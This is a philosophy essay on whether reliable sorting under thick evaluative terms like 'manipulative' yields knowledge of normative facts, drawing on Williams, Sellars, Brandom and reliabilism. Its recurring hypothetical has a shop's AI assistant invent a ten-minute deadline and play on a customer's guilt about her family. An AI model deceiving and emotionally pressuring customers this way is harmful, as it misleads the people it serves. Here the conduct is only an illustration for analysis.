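# Can reliable sorting under terms such as "cruel" and "manipulative" amount to knowledge of normative facts?

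## The question and the terms it uses

People evaluate one another in two kinds of vocabulary. Words such as "good", "wrong" and "ought" are very general, so someone who hears that an act was wrong learns almost nothing about what happened. Words such as "cruel", "generous" and "manipulative" describe as well as evaluate. An act is selfish, for example, only if the agent put herself ahead of other people. Philosophers call evaluative concepts with little descriptive content *thin* and those with substantial descriptive content *thick*.

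Most adults apply thick terms quickly and agree over a wide range of cases. Philosophers disagree about what this skill amounts to. Perhaps a person who correctly calls an act cruel thereby knows a normative fact, one that in itself bears on what there is reason to do. Perhaps she knows an ordinary fact about the act and adds her disapproval. Or she may sort acts reliably without knowing any fact of either kind. The same question arises for classifiers, the computer systems that assign such labels to texts.

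### Thick and thin concepts

Kirchin's *Thick Evaluation* (2017) introduces the contrast with an imaginary person, Maddy. Calling her bad conveys little beyond disapproval, while calling her wicked also conveys some idea of how she treats people. The contrast also appears outside morality. "It would be wrong to walk along the cliff edge" gives a reason to keep off, while "the edge is dangerous" also hints at what the edge is like, perhaps high and crumbling. Pekka Väyrynen's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists further examples from the assessment of thinkers ("gullible", "open-minded") and from aesthetics ("banal", "gracious").

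The *extension* of a term is the set of cases to which it correctly applies, and the cases in a thick term's extension can differ widely. Kicking a dog is cruel, teasing a sensitive person is cruel, and forgetting to invite someone to a party is cruel at least sometimes. A doctor who causes pain by drawing fluid from a patient's spine is not being cruel. (These examples come from the philosopher Margaret Little. Väyrynen discusses them in *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance*, a supplement to his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.) Most people can sort all four cases, but hardly anyone could write down the rule for doing so.

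Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He seems to have adapted it from "thick description", a phrase the anthropologist Clifford Geertz had borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. For Ryle, a thick description presents what someone does as an action with a purpose, not just as a bodily movement. Such a description need not be evaluative, but Williams's thick concepts are. His examples include treachery, brutality, courage and gratitude. He calls these concepts "world-guided" because how someone behaved settles whether the term applies, and people who have learned the term can agree about a new case. He also calls them "action-guiding" because the fact that the term applies often gives somebody a reason to act, though other reasons may outweigh it.

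The distinction predates the phrase. R. M. Hare, who held that moral judgements are at bottom prescriptions, separated "primarily" from "secondarily" evaluative words in *The Language of Morals* (1952). Brent Kyle notes in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* that Hare himself, decades later, identified the secondarily evaluative words with thick terms. Hare thought that one could in principle separate such a word into a description, which determines what it applies to, and an added prescription. Philosophers now call this *disentangling*, and Williams was among those who denied that it always works.

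Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of thick concepts. Eklund (2011), in *What are Thick Concepts?*, objects that being world-guided does not distinguish thick concepts from thin ones, since on many views the world also settles what is good. Kirchin holds that thick concepts are wholly evaluative, not a mixture of description and evaluation, and that they differ from thin ones in being more specific.

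The rough definition is enough to pose the question about knowledge, but Eklund concludes from his objection that thick and thin are kinds of concept, and that it is unwise to treat them as kinds of property. Two concepts can pick out one property. A utilitarian may hold that "good" picks out the property of producing the most happiness, which anyone can describe without an evaluative word. So knowing that "manipulative" is an evaluative word doesn't settle whether the property it picks out is normative. A neutral description of the property wouldn't show that it isn't normative either, since the utilitarian considers producing the most happiness to be as normative as any property.

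### A message from a shopping assistant

A customer on a retailer's website hesitates over a purchase. The site's automated shopping assistant tells her that the offer ends in ten minutes and that waiting would let her family down. The assistant invented the deadline. Later, someone who knows the shop's offers reads the exchange and immediately labels the message "manipulative".

The label looks right. For it to express knowledge of a normative fact, though, three things have to hold:

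1. The reader's verdicts track some property of the messages.
2. That property is normative.
3. Her relation to it is knowledge.

Tracking concerns how her verdicts vary across cases. She has what philosophers call a *reliable responsive disposition*, a natural or trained tendency to respond dependably in different ways to different kinds of case. If the assistant had truthfully said that the sale closed on Friday and had not mentioned the family, she would have withheld the label. She need not be perfect, and she may be unsure about borderline cases. Williams remarks that disagreements about such cases can even help to show how the facts control a term.

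Some philosophers have doubted that evaluative words pick out properties. *Non-cognitivism* is the view that evaluative judgements mainly express attitudes or prescriptions and do not report facts. A. J. Ayer, one of its best-known defenders, extended it to words such as "hideous". Kyle points out that generalising this would have the odd result that there is no fact about whether a man accused of murder committed it. Most non-cognitivists therefore grant that thick terms have a descriptive side, which a speaker can get right or wrong, and dispute the second condition instead.

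A *normative property* is one whose presence in itself bears on what there is reason to do, feel or avoid. A wet floor gives people a reason to tread carefully, but only because they might fall and get hurt. If manipulativeness is normative, the fact that a sales message is manipulative counts against sending it apart from any harm that results, even if the customer would have been glad of the purchase. Philosophers dispute what it takes for a property to be normative in this sense, and some doubt that any property is.

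We can start with a thin account on which knowledge is true belief that is not right by luck. Williams illustrates the condition about luck with someone who looks at a die and sees a six. She knows that it has come up six, roughly because, if it had come up four, she would have looked and believed that it was a four. Only alternatives moderately like the actual situation count, so it does not matter what she would have believed if a conjuror had swapped the die. Many philosophers also require, for instance, that the knower understand what she believes or have some grounds for trusting herself. Much of the disagreement among the answers below is about these extra requirements.

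Each of the three conditions can fail while the other two hold. Philosophers of language have worked most on the second. Eklund considers people who reject the prudish view of sexuality behind the word "lewd". They can refuse to use the word, but they can hardly deny that it applies to some acts. Suppose, as he does for simplicity, that the description that goes with "lewd" is "an overt display of sexuality". These people can reliably pick out such displays and know that they are displays, while denying that this gives anyone a reason to condemn the acts. If they are right, they track and know a property that is not normative. Someone could say the same about the shopping assistant, that the reader knows it put false pressure on the customer, but whether that was bad is a further question.

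Now suppose that manipulativeness is normative and that the reader is very good at spotting it. A software fault puts a message from another chat on her screen. She correctly judges it manipulative and comes to believe that the assistant manipulated this customer. Her belief is true, but only because the assistant also sent this customer the ten-minute message, which she never saw. Her skill is intact, but she does not know that the assistant manipulated this customer, because her belief is true by luck.

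Removing the tracking while keeping the rest takes a more contrived story, because a person whose only source is her own sorting will normally lose the knowledge along with the tracking. A poor judge, for example, might call any sales message manipulative when she is tired. A careful colleague who has examined one exchange then tells her that the message in it really is manipulative. If people can learn such things on another's word (some philosophers doubt it), she knows a normative fact, but not through her own sorting.

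The three conditions don't cover whether people display knowledge in using one thick concept rather than another. Williams separates this question from what they know when they use the concept. The members of a society might be expert at telling who is chaste without ever having asked whether chastity is worth caring about. The question about the shopping assistant is what the reader knows when she calls the message manipulative. Whether she is right to sort messages by manipulativeness is a separate question, although the two prove hard to keep apart.

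### Reaching a verdict and defending it

The reader gave her verdict at once. As far as she can tell, she did not infer it from the false deadline, the appeal to guilt and a definition. If she is right, her verdict was a *non-inferential judgement*, one that a person does not reach by reasoning from other judgements. Judging by sight that a traffic light is red is an everyday example.

She can still defend the verdict. If someone asks her why the message was manipulative, she will answer that there was no deadline and that the assistant played on the customer's sense of duty to her family. That is a decent argument, but she need not have gone through it silently before reaching the verdict.

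Brandom argues in *No Experience Necessary* (2000) that a report can be made without inference even if the person who makes it would defend it with one. His example is a physicist who works with a cloud chamber, a device in which subatomic particles leave visible trails of vapour. As a beginner, she reports a hooked trail and infers that a particle called a mu meson was present. With practice, she reports the meson directly, but if a colleague challenges her, she infers its presence from the shape of the trail. In Brandom's view, she falls back on the trail because she is more reliable about the shapes of trails than about mesons, and because many more people can report those shapes reliably.

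The defence of "manipulative" has the same form. Anyone with access to the shop's records can check whether the offer really ended in ten minutes, and people who disagree about manipulation will agree on that. So the reader's ability to give reasons doesn't show how she reached her verdict. Her speed doesn't show it either, because people can reason quickly and without noticing that they are doing it.

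This example is harder than the traffic light because nothing in the words "ends in ten minutes" shows that they are false. The reader recognised the trick only because she already knew about the offer, and a colleague without that knowledge might have seen a pushy but honest reminder. Philosophers can reasonably disagree about whether a verdict that depends so heavily on prior knowledge is non-inferential or uses that knowledge as a premise.

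### Five answers

There are five main answers. All are compatible with the claim that a competent reader's verdicts track something, but they differ on what she tracks and what else she needs in order to know it.

- Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom supply the materials for saying that a reader with the right training, who also grasps what her label commits her to, can observe that the message is manipulative much as the physicist observes mesons, even if the fact is a normative one.
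- For a *reliabilist*, a true belief is knowledge when a sufficiently reliable process produced it, so the reader's way of forming such verdicts has to be dependable, and she need not be able to say how it works.
- John McDowell holds that there is a fact here to be seen, but that nobody who stands wholly outside the concerns behind a word like "manipulative" could see where it applies.
- Williams allows that the reader may have knowledge, of a kind that belongs to a particular way of life with its own stock of thick concepts, and he adds that reflection on those concepts can destroy it.
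- On an answer that descends from Hare, the reader tracks, and may well know, something non-normative about the message, while the disapproval comes from her attitudes or from the way people customarily use the word.

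## The answer that trained observers can see normative facts: Sellars and Brandom

Wilfrid Sellars's essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) is mainly about how people know the contents of their own minds, and its examples of what people observe are things like the colour of a necktie. Robert Brandom thinks that nothing in its account of observation limits what people can observe to colours and shapes, so someone with the right training could observe normative facts too. If he is right, the reader of the shopping assistant's message may see that it is manipulative in the same sense in which she sees that a traffic light is red.

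### Two abilities

In *The Centrality of Sellars’ Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom says that every observation involves two abilities. One is a reliable responsive disposition, which is so common that even a lump of iron has one, since it rusts in some environments and not in others. A parrot could learn to squawk "That's red" when something red is in view. If it did so on exactly the occasions when a person would say the same words, it would sort things as well as the person does.

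The parrot still isn't reporting anything, because "red" is only a noise to it. It doesn't treat a thing's being scarlet as a reason to call it red, or its being red as a reason to call it coloured and to deny that it is green. A person does, and this is the other ability. It belongs to a practice Sellars called "the game of giving and asking for reasons". Someone who makes a claim in this game commits herself to something that other people can use as a premise and can ask her to justify. She has to be able to tell, at least roughly, what her claim follows from, what follows from it and what it rules out. These connections make up the claim's *inferential role*. She needs a practical grasp of them but doesn't have to be able to list them.

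Better sorting would not help the parrot. Brandom (2019), in *Week 8 Notes*, imagines a device that lights up if and only if the thing it points at is "gleeb". It never errs, so there is a right and a wrong way to apply the label. But someone who points it at her kettle and sees the light come on has learned nothing about the kettle, because she has no idea what follows from being gleeb. A classifier that attached "manipulative" to the right messages and could do nothing further with the word would be in the same position. (Whether a language model, which can also produce reasons, is better placed is a harder question.)

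Brandom doubts that there is an exact amount of the inferential role that a speaker must master. If a two-year-old says "The house is on fire", adults don't usually take him to have claimed that it is. They do hold a five-year-old responsible for the same words, and ask her how she knows and what they should do about it. Whether an utterance counts as a claim therefore depends partly on how other speakers treat it. Brandom compares this with the age at which a signature on a loan becomes binding. Some seventeen-year-olds understand loans better than some twenty-two-year-olds, but a community that holds only the older ones to their signatures is not making a mistake about anyone's mind.

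A person can also exercise one of the two abilities without the other on a particular occasion, and Sellars uses this to explain why people talk about how things look. John works in a tie shop that has just installed electric lights, and under them he keeps calling blue ties green. Once he learns of this mistake, he says that such a tie "looks green". He is still inclined to call it green, but he doesn't commit himself to its being green. *No Experience Necessary* generalizes this account to everything people can report without inference. If people can report cruelty without inference, they can also use "looks cruel" in this way. Someone who sees a man pinning down a howling dog might say that this looks cruel, but not that it is cruel, because the man could be a vet.

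### Mesons and chicks

If observation requires only these two abilities, what people can observe depends on their training and equipment. In Brandom's example, astronomers could at first only infer that Pluto existed, from disturbances in Neptune's orbit. With better telescopes they could observe it, though only its relation to them had changed. Mu mesons likewise become observable to a physicist who learns to report them directly from hooked trails in a cloud chamber.

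For Brandom, the inferential role of the physicist's words determines whether she is reporting the meson or, as one might object, only the trail. Her disposition to respond doesn't determine this, because her report comes at the end of a chain of events that includes the meson, the trail and the image on her retina, and these reliably occur together. But her report implies that the thing in the chamber is much smaller than a finger, which doesn't follow from something's being a hooked trail, so she is reporting the meson.

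When a colleague challenges her, she falls back on the trail to defend a report she has already made. Brandom points out that people can defend reports of colour in a similar way. If someone doubts my report that a thing is red, I can answer that I am good at telling red things in this light and that I was inclined to call this one red. That is an argument that the thing is red, but nobody would conclude from it that I had originally inferred the colour.

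Some reports do rest on a criterion. In *No Experience Necessary*, Brandom describes recognising a white oak by the rounded lobes of its leaves. A speaker who is challenged can give reasons for "red" as well as for "white oak", so the fact that the reader can give reasons for "manipulative" doesn't settle whether her verdict rests on a criterion, like "white oak", or does not, like "red".

The chicken sexers are a more extreme case. Suppose that some people can learn to tell male from female newly hatched chicks just by having a trainer correct them until they are reliable. They don't know which features they are responding to, but they come to know that they get it right. Brandom holds that when one of them correctly calls a chick male, he has observed that it is male, even if he thinks he does it by sight and later discovers that he does it by smell. (Brandom had heard that this was true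 of real chicken sexers, but his argument doesn't need it to be.) We could find out which sense he uses by dimming the lights, then blocking his nose, and seeing which makes him less accurate.

McDowell accepts that such people know something but distinguishes their blind responses from genuine perception. He also disputes the reading of Sellars behind the example. In *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, McDowell (2018) argues against Brandom's idea that, for Sellars, experience contributes to knowledge only by causing beliefs.

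Most people who use a thick term such as "cruel" cannot say what all cruel acts have in common. If Brandom is right about the chicks, this doesn't prevent them from observing cruelty. The chicken sexers must still know what it means for a chick to be male, for instance that it will never lay eggs. Someone who observes cruelty must likewise know what calling an act cruel commits her to.

### From mesons to norms

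At the end of *No Experience Necessary*, Brandom extends the account to norms. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A true report is observational knowledge if the speaker made it without inference, by exercising a reliable disposition to apply the concept to states of affairs of that kind, and if she knows that she is reliable.
2. People can master normative vocabulary, whether it concerns what words mean or how it is proper to behave.
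3. People can learn to apply some of this vocabulary reliably and without inference, as a response to normative states of affairs.
4. So, when such people know that they are reliable, their true reports are observational knowledge of normative states of affairs.

Brandom states the second and third steps as conditions, that I have mastered the vocabulary and that I can learn to apply it in this way. His main reason for thinking that people meet them comes from language. A fluent speaker hears what someone is saying without having to work it out from the noises. Brandom takes what someone means to be a normative matter, since it settles what she has committed herself to and what would make her claim correct. If a friend says "I'll collect you at eight", you hear her commit herself to coming. On this view, anyone who can follow a conversation routinely observes normative facts.

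Someone who accepts the first step for mesons and chicks has no obvious reason to reject it for norms. The third step is more open to dispute. It assumes that there are normative states of affairs, which many non-cognitivists deny, and that people's responses can vary reliably with them. Brandom explains what makes a response a report *of* something by saying that the thing reported is an element in the causal chain that leads to the response. The meson is in the chain that leads to the physicist's words. The kick and the dog's yelp are in the chain that leads someone to say "That was cruel", but it is less clear that the cruelty is. Brandom writes of "normatively specified states of affairs", which suggests that the cruelty may be the kick itself under a normative description, but he doesn't defend that identification in the essay.

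An example that Brandom takes from Michael Dummett in *Articulating Reasons* (2000) raises a further difficulty. People who used the wartime insult "Boche" applied it to others because they were German, and concluded that they were barbarous and prone to cruelty. A propagandist could apply the word without hesitation and almost without error, and know exactly what his audience would infer from it, so he would have both abilities. But he would not be observing that Germans are barbarous, because the inference from nationality to barbarity is bad.

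The argument excludes the propagandist only because it requires *true* reports. "Manipulative" also licenses an inference from what the shop did to a reason against doing it. If that inference is good, the reader's report can be true, and she may then know by observation what she reports. We can't determine from the account of observation whether the inference is good. Someone who rejects the inference will describe the reader much as Brandom would describe the propagandist.

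Brandom suspects that thick moral terms differ from other observational terms in how people can learn to apply them. He imagines learning to sort pottery fragments into piles he calls "ping" and "pong", with all the Toltec pieces in one and all the Aztec pieces in the other, without having either concept. That seems possible, but he finds it hard to conceive how a person who lacked all the relevant concepts could learn to sort cases of courage, cruelty or justice in this way. If he is right, nobody could reliably sort cases of cruelty without some understanding, whereas the parrot can respond reliably to red without any. Brandom raises this as a question at the end of the essay and gives no argument for it.

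### Knowing that one is reliable

The requirement that the observer know her own reliability comes from sections 35 to 38 of *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, where Sellars asks what gives authority to someone's remark "This is green". Part of the answer is that people who say this in normal light are usually right, so a hearer can infer that something green is present. But we can make the same kind of inference from a thermometer reading, and a thermometer has no knowledge. Sellars therefore adds that the speaker must recognise the authority of her remark, which means knowing that, in standard conditions, her saying "This is green" is a reliable sign of something green. It follows that nobody can know a single fact by observation without knowing some general facts about when such reports can be trusted.

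This may lead to a regress. Presumably she learned that she was reliable from earlier occasions when she correctly called things green. But to know by observation that those things were green, she would already have had to know that she was reliable. That would have required still earlier observations, so she could never have made a first one.

Sellars replies that she must now know things about those earlier occasions that she need not have known at the time. As a small child she said "green" in front of green things much as the parrot says "red". Later, when she has the concepts, she can remember that those things were green and that she called them green, and cite this as evidence. In a note added in 1963, Sellars explained that a person can have direct knowledge of a past fact that she could not have put into concepts at the time.

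The reply stops the regress from running back through her life, but it relies heavily on memory, and few adults can recall the occasions when they learned a colour word. It also makes her knowledge from particular observations and her knowledge of her own reliability depend on each other. Sellars accepts this. In a sentence that Brandom quotes, he says that empirical knowledge is rational because it is a self-correcting enterprise that "can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once".

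Moral education could fit this pattern. A child may at first call acts "cruel" because her parents do. Later, when she understands the word better, she may count those occasions as evidence that she can tell cruel acts from others. They are good evidence only if her parents were mostly right.

Brandom has not always asked for as much as Sellars. In *No Experience Necessary* the observer knows that she is reliable, and so do the chicken sexers. In a reply to Jürgen Habermas from the same year, he says that observation takes only the capacity to respond reliably to a state of affairs by applying the relevant concepts. His book *Making It Explicit* (1994) explains how the weaker requirement could be enough. To credit a person with knowledge, on the account given there, is to do three things:

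- to treat her as committed to a claim;
- to treat her as entitled to that commitment;
- to commit oneself to the same claim.

The person who gives the credit can base the entitlement on the observer's reliability, even if the observer could not cite it herself.

Suppose the reader of the shopping assistant's message doubts her ability to recognize manipulation, but a colleague has checked hundreds of her past verdicts and found them sound. By Sellars's standard she doesn't know that the message is manipulative, but following *Making It Explicit*, her colleague can say that she does. To do so, he has to decide over what range of messages to measure her reliability, and fake-barn cases have shown that this choice is awkward. He must also accept the claim he credits her with knowing, that the message is manipulative. An observer who wants to stay neutral about manipulation can report that the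 reader sorts messages consistently, but cannot say in this sense that she knows.

### Facts that people institute

Habermas objected that Brandom's talk of normative facts blurs the difference between what people find in the world and what they settle by their own decisions. In *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, Brandom answers that he can draw this difference within the class of facts. He takes a fact to be a true claim, where "claim" means what someone claims, not the act of claiming it. One way to sort facts is by the vocabulary needed to state them. Stating normative facts requires normative vocabulary, whose function is to make explicit a commitment to some pattern of reasoning about what to do.

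Habermas's example was the expectation that bank employees wear neckties. Brandom says that if taking a job at the bank commits people to wearing one, then it is a normative fact that they are committed. That fact would not exist if nobody treated anyone as bound by anything. Brandom thinks the same is true of all the facts about commitment and entitlement that his theory of language appeals to. Social practice institutes them, and there were none before creatures began to treat one another as committed and entitled. By contrast, whether the universe has enough mass to eventually collapse does not depend on how anyone treats anyone else.

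People can be wrong about facts that they have instituted. Brandom holds that if I am committed to bringing something about, I am also committed to whatever is necessary for it, whether or not I realise it. Someone who promises to be in Leeds by noon, when only the nine o'clock train will get her there in time, has committed herself to catching that train even if she has never seen the timetable. So an observer can be right or wrong about what she has committed herself to.

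"Cruel" plausibly counts as normative vocabulary by Brandom's definition, if calling an act cruel commits the speaker to treating its cruelty as a reason against doing it. It is much less plausible that social practice makes acts cruel, since kicking a dog for fun seems cruel even in a community where nobody has ever minded.

Brandom claims that practices institute the commitments involved in using language, but in a note he leaves open whether there are also normative facts that no practice instituted. He is not especially attached to that idea and allows that it may turn out to be incoherent. *Making It Explicit* avoids the subject of morality, and he points out that the words "morality" and "ethics" do not occur in it. He sketches two very different ways a moral theorist might build on the book, and endorses neither. One is to deny that moral reasons have anything in common that sets them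 apart from other good reasons for acting. The other, in the spirit of Kant and Habermas, is to look for obligations that people take on simply by talking and reasoning with one another, such as an obligation to recognise other speakers and treat them in certain ways. That approach might explain what is wrong with manipulating a customer, but it is harder to see how it would apply to the dog, who doesn't give or ask for reasons.

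Brandom's account partly covers the shopping assistant's message. When the shop told the customer, through its assistant, that the offer ended in ten minutes, it made a claim it was not entitled to make. That is the kind of normative fact Brandom describes, and a reader who knows the offers might perceive it as directly as she perceives what the words mean. But "manipulative" also implies something wrong with playing on a person's sense of duty to her family, and this doesn't follow from anything about what claims commit people to.

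### Whether normative words can report

The argument's greatest weakness is its tension with Brandom's own view of what normative words are for. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, Brandom (2018) groups them with logical words and words for probability, and says that in making claims with such vocabulary "we are not representing or describing how the world is". He follows Sellars, who thought philosophers had wrongly looked down on expressions that do not describe, and who calls them "not inferior, just different" in a passage Brandom quotes elsewhere. Sellars counted "knows" among these expressions. As Brandom (2026) explains, to call something a case of knowing is to place it among reasons, not to describe it. If "cruel" belongs here too, a person who says "That was cruel" is mainly doing something other than describing, and it is unclear what she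 could be reporting.

Brandom's definitions remove part of the puzzle. He defines a fact as a true claim and a report as a claim that someone makes without inference. On these definitions, normative claims can state facts without describing anything in Sellars's narrow sense. Reliability is more difficult. The reader is reliable if the messages she calls manipulative usually are. To check that, we need to know what is true of a message when she is right, and we can't learn that from an account of what she is doing when she speaks.

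Brandom gives a tentative reply in his 2019 notes, although it concerns "looks" and not normative words. Sellars thought that someone who says "The tie looks green" is withholding a commitment, and he concluded that her words have no descriptive content. Brandom doubts the conclusion. In "If the tie looks green, John will take it outside", the speaker isn't withholding a commitment about the tie, but "the tie looks green" still contributes to what she says. This is the Frege-Geach problem, which non-cognitivists also face, because "If that was cruel, he should apologise" doesn't condemn anyone. Brandom suggests that one might somehow derive a "residual, parasitic, secondary descriptive content" from the expressive use of words like "looks". He calls this "just a hand-wave in the direction of a strategy".

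In the same notes he looks for something similar in talk of necessity. Someone who says that pure copper necessarily conducts electricity is endorsing an inference from "copper" to "conducts electricity". But her claim is not about inferences, and it could be true even if nobody had ever made one. Brandom announces a parallel thesis about normative vocabulary but doesn't say in the notes what a normative claim would describe in this secondary way. There are at least two candidates, and neither gives him everything he needs.

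Suppose that the secondary content of "The message was manipulative" is that the shop invented a deadline and brought up the customer's family in order to make a sale. The reader can report that, but anyone can state it without normative vocabulary, so by Brandom's definition it is not a normative fact. Now suppose that the secondary content is that the message violated a commitment that sellers have. That is a normative fact, and a trained reader might well perceive it. But then manipulation depends on what sellers have committed themselves to, and a critic may think that the customs of a whole trade are manipulative. Brandom can reply that people are committed to more than they realise, so the trade may be breaking commitments it has never acknowledged. His account leaves open whether anyone's commitments extend far enough to make it cruel to kick a dog in a community that enjoys the spectacle.

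## The answer that reliability alone is enough, and how reliability could be checked

For Sellars, the reader of the shopping assistant's message has knowledge only if she also knows that she is reliable about such messages. Reliabilists drop this requirement. A true belief can be formed reliably even if the believer has no opinion about her own reliability.

### Knowledge without reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces the idea back to Frank Ramsey, who held, in remarks published in 1931 after his death, that a belief is knowledge if it is true, certain and came from a reliable process. In 1973 David Armstrong compared such a belief to the reading on a good thermometer, since it indicates the truth as the reading indicates the temperature, whether or not the believer can say why. According to an earlier version of the entry, Armstrong held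 that a belief someone holds without inference is knowledge if it has properties that guarantee its truth by the laws of nature. Few people's verdicts about cruelty would meet this strict condition.

Alvin Goldman required less in "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979). The paper is about justification, which most philosophers regard as one requirement for knowledge. People consider beliefs unjustified when they come from wishful thinking or guesswork, which often produce false beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning produce mostly true ones. Goldman proposed that a belief is justified when the process that caused it produces a high proportion of true beliefs. He didn't specify the proportion, but it has to be well above half.

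He added a separate rule that an inferred belief is justified if the beliefs it rests on are justified and the reasoning usually leads from true premises to true conclusions. So a reliabilist need not decide whether the reader inferred her verdict from the false deadline. If she did, she needs a justified belief about the deadline and a reliable way of moving from such beliefs to verdicts. Otherwise, her way of recognising manipulation has to be reliable.

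Imagine a man who tells cruel acts from kind ones and gets 95 in every 100 right, but can't say what made an act cruel. For Goldman, this doesn't matter as long as the man's verdicts come from a process that is usually right.

Brandom, in *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism*, accepts that reliability alone can be enough for knowledge. His example is an expert who can tell Toltec from Aztec pottery by eye but distrusts her first impressions and always runs chemical tests before she publishes. When the tests confirm one of these impressions, he thinks colleagues who have noticed her reliability can reasonably say she knew before running them.

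Brandom also thinks that such cases must be exceptional. If the expert trusted her eye, she would have a reason for her belief, namely that she is good at this. And in a community where nobody could give a reason, nobody could have the idea of reliability, because calling someone reliable means treating her word as a reason to believe what she says. Knowledge also requires belief, and for him a response from which nothing follows, like the parrot's, isn't a belief.

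Whether the man who sorts cruel from kind acts knows that an act was cruel therefore depends on whether he draws conclusions from his sorting. If he concludes that the act wasn't kind and that the agent should stop, then he believes it was cruel, even if he can't explain what made it cruel, and a reliabilist can count that belief as knowledge. If he only sorts acts into two groups and concludes nothing, he has no belief for a reliabilist to assess.

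Even in the better case, reliabilism doesn't settle whether he knows anything normative, because it explains what turns true belief into knowledge but not which property "cruel" refers to.

Ernest Sosa allows that the man is missing something. In *The Virtue Epistemologist*, an interview with Marshall, he compares judging with archery. A shot is *apt* if it hits the target because of the archer's skill, and a belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence. Sosa calls apt belief "animal" knowledge. Suppose Diana, a huntress, is drunk and takes a very long shot in the dark. She may still hit the target because of her skill, but she chose the shot badly. "Reflective" knowledge also requires competence at choosing, which means judging how likely one is to be wrong and holding back when the risk is too high.

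The silent sorter may have animal knowledge that an act was cruel. To have reflective knowledge, he would need to be able to tell the cases he can judge from those he can't. For instance, he might know that he is bad at judging teasing between close friends, and suspend judgement when he sees it. He could learn this without learning what cruel acts have in common. Hilary Kornblith has objected that reflective knowledge isn't superior to animal knowledge and that the two aren't distinct kinds. Perrine defends Sosa on both points. Even if Kornblith is right, it is useful to know which verdicts the sorter would himself have withheld.

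### Norman and Truetemp

The best-known objections to reliabilism describe people whose beliefs are reliable but do not seem to be knowledge. Laurence BonJour (1980) imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance and no evidence for or against his having it. One day this power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, but no image or sensation accompanies the belief. BonJour thinks Norman is not justified in believing it.

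Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp (1990) is similar. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* quotes the case in full. A surgeon has implanted a tiny device in Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and makes him think of it. Truetemp knows nothing about the device, and he accepts the thoughts without ever looking at a thermometer. He thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is, but Lehrer says he surely doesn't know it.

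A reliabilist can insist that Norman and Truetemp do know. Many find that hard to believe, so reliabilists have looked for other replies. Goldman later suggested that people judge beliefs using mental lists of good and bad ways of forming them. Clairvoyance sounds like something on the bad list, so people reject Norman's belief even after reading that his power is reliable. This may explain the reaction, but it doesn't settle whether the reaction is mistaken. Jack Lyons instead adds the condition that a belief someone has not inferred is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning together with innate constraints, as eyesight did. Readers tend to assume that Norman's power arrived suddenly, perhaps after an accident with radioactive waste, and such a power would not meet this condition. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* makes a related proposal for those who,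 like Sosa, explain knowledge by skill. An archer gets her skill from practice and instruction, and Truetemp has had neither.

Other writers fault Norman and Truetemp for what they fail to take into account. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) finds several existing replies unsuccessful and appeals to higher-order defeat, in which, roughly, a belief loses its justification because there are grounds for doubting its source. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, rejects BonJour's case against views of this kind because he thinks it relies on a questionable idea of what rationality and responsibility require.

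Philosophers have also questioned how much the stories can show. James Beebe argues in *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties* that Lehrer describes Truetemp in too little detail and that readers fill in the gaps wrongly. A real person, he argues, would have to adjust a great deal before such a device gave him accurate beliefs. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) found in *The instability of philosophical intuitions* that people's verdicts on Truetemp depended on what they had read beforehand. Those who had just considered a clear case of knowledge were less willing to say that Truetemp knew the temperature.

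The man who sorts cruel from kind acts is in a better position than Norman. He presumably began with some natural sensitivity to distress, and other people corrected him for years, so he meets Lyons's condition and has had the practice that Truetemp lacks. A closer parallel to Truetemp would be a shopper with an implant that makes her think "manipulative" whenever a message is manipulative. If she doesn't know about the implant, anyone who denies that Truetemp knows the temperature should also deny that she knows the message is manipulative.

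The replies have different implications for the ordinary sorter, however. If Truetemp doesn't know the temperature because he has no history of learning, the sorter can know without giving reasons. But if Truetemp doesn't know it because he has no evidence that his thoughts are reliable, the sorter needs such evidence too. He may well have it, since he will have noticed that other people usually agree with him. The strength of that evidence depends on how well agreement indicates reliability.

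### Reliable about which messages?

Reliabilists also have to say which type of process produced a belief. Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the example of Smith, who looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree nearby. He used perception, or more narrowly, vision, or even the recognition of maples in bright light, and each of these types has its own rate of success. If no single type is the relevant one, there is no answer to whether Smith's belief is justified.

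Lyons proposes that psychology picks out the type. The type consists of the procedure Smith's mind used to handle the information, together with whatever affects that procedure in a lawlike way, such as the light and how he directed his attention. Erik Olsson relies on ordinary speech instead, because people asked how Smith formed his belief will tend to give the same kind of answer ("he saw it"). Martin Jönsson found some support for this. He showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions, and the viewers largely agreed on which verb described how each character had done so. Goldman later replied that nobody needs an exact description. Someone who watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her shots at the gym can tell that her method is reliable without being able to specify it.

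These replies are more about what goes on in the believer than about her surroundings. Geraldine, for example, always plays at the same gym. Goldman himself had shown in 1976 that surroundings matter, with an example he credits to Carl Ginet. Henry is driving through the country, sees a barn and believes it is one. His eyes are good and the light is clear. Unknown to him, the area is full of façades that look just like barns from the road, and he happens to be looking at the only real barn. Most philosophers agree with Goldman that Henry doesn't know it is a barn, because around there he can't tell barns from façades.

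Brandom extends the example by supposing that the county has 999 façades and one barn, but that the other ninety-nine counties in the state have only real barns. Then Henry is unreliable in the county and reliable in the state. If façades predominate in all the other states, he is unreliable in the country as a whole, and if barns predominate abroad, he is reliable in the world. In the smallest class, which contains only this look at this barn, he is right every time. All these descriptions of where he is are true, and Brandom argues that nothing in nature determines which class is the correct one for measuring his reliability.

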